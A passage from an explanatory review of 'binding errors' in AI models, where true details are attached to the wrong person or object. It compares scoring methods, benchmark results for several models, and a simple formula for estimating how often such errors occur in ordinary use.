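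FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, splits a text into short statements and checks each one against Wikipedia. The false biography scores 100%, because some page about a Dick Hanley supports each statement. Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, first groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks the whole group against the page of the person it fits best. If seven statements fit the swimmer and three fit only the other man, the score is 70%. The gap between the two scores is the share of statements that are true only of another person with the same name.

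Human judges scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last column is the gap divided by the total number of statements that failed the stricter check.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | Gap as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 points | 78% |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 points | 52% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 points | 76% |

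In this task, most of the false statements were true facts attached to the wrong person. ChatGPT did best mainly because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person it mentioned. Llama-2-13b-chat nearly always wrote a single biography, which contained facts about 1.7 people on average. These models are several generations old, and Chiang and Lee chose names that at least two people on Wikipedia share, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models or biographies in general.

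The passages had titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the input determined which dates belonged to which person, and the mistakes fit the definition of a binding error. But a model that made them may have treated all the passages as being about one man, rather than distinguishing two people and then mixing them up.

Automatic scoring missed many of these errors. When GPT-3.5 models grouped and checked the statements in the same biographies, the gap for Llama-2-13b-chat was 8.9 points instead of 16.4. Similarly, the main detection model in *HAD* was worst at recognising factual inference errors, the type that includes confusion between individuals, and often marked them as correct. Studies that rely on a language model to find false statements may therefore undercount those that combine true details.

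Systems that compress their input may be especially prone to binding errors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Long Context Reasoning over Compressed Memory via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that compresses long documents into a smaller set of internal vectors before it answers questions. They examined 128 of its wrong answers by hand and attributed 17% to compression that had blurred similar entities together. In their example, the documents list William Johnson's birth year as 1856 and Wilson Johnson's as 1860, but the system answers that Wilson was born in 1856. This resembles the loss that Huang and colleagues measured when a vision model summarised a whole picture in one vector. Chen and colleagues did not count swaps separately, so the 17% may include other mistakes, and some swaps may be in their other error categories. They also inferred the cause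 from the answers and did not test it by varying the degree of compression.

### Current frontier models

The best current models make few mistakes on simple questions of any kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them about pictures. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, Gemini 4 Neon 96.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4%. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of answering all four variants correctly on every one of four tries was lower, at 92.4%.

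Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. A language model sorted the errors by cause and attributed 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting, which leaves 19% for all other errors of perception. Kelly and colleagues don't list binding errors as a separate cause, but several of the causes they do list could include them. In one question, the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. If it gives the colour of the second letter, the error could count as a misjudged position or a misread colour, and it may also be a binding error. In another, the model must count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. A model that assigns the steam to the wrong mug may only appear to have miscounted.

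GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of tries, so misbinding can't have affected more than 2.2% of its final answers on this test. That limit suggests that the 7.55% for commercial models in *InstaBind-Lite* is already out of date. Google has withdrawn Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the two models behind that figure, and its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored only 83.8% on Kelly and colleagues' test. The comparison is indirect, because nobody has yet published results for the newest models on a test that separates misbinding from other errors.

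Simple pictures can still be difficult for models if the questions are different. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions that people can answer by looking, and the best of eight models answered only 65.6% correctly, even with three tries per question. The paper acknowledges that accuracy alone does not show what caused an error.

### From test rates to ordinary use

A misbinding rate on a special test is not the share of false outputs that are binding errors in ordinary use. Let *q* be the share of requests in which a swap is possible, because the input describes at least two entities with the same kind of attribute. Let *b* be the rate of binding errors on those requests, and *e* the rate of all other false answers across all requests. If no answer contains more than one error, then

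share of false answers that are binding errors = *qb* / (*qb* + *e*).

The tests estimate *b* for one kind of material, but the share of false answers that are binding errors depends just as much on *q* and *e*. Suppose that *b* is 7.55% and *e* is 5%. Binding errors then make up 7% of false answers if a swap is possible in one request in twenty, and 43% if it is possible in half of all requests. These values of *q* and *e* are invented, and no study described here measures *q*.

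The tests don't estimate *b* for ordinary material either. Researchers mostly choose inputs that make errors likely, such as crowded groups of similar objects, shared names or hundreds of competing updates. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group had failed it. But some choices make the tests easier than real use. Xu and colleagues removed pictures with heavy overlap, strong reflections, tiny objects or uncertain colours, and their questions cover only colour. The published rates therefore may not even be upper limits.

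A direct estimate would start from a random sample of real requests and check every false statement in the responses against the input. For each one, the researcher would record whether the attribute belongs to another entity in the input and how often such a match would occur by chance. The reading errors in *LongMemEval-V2* would be a practical starting point, because the model had the right evidence in its input each time and these errors have already been separated from retrieval failures.
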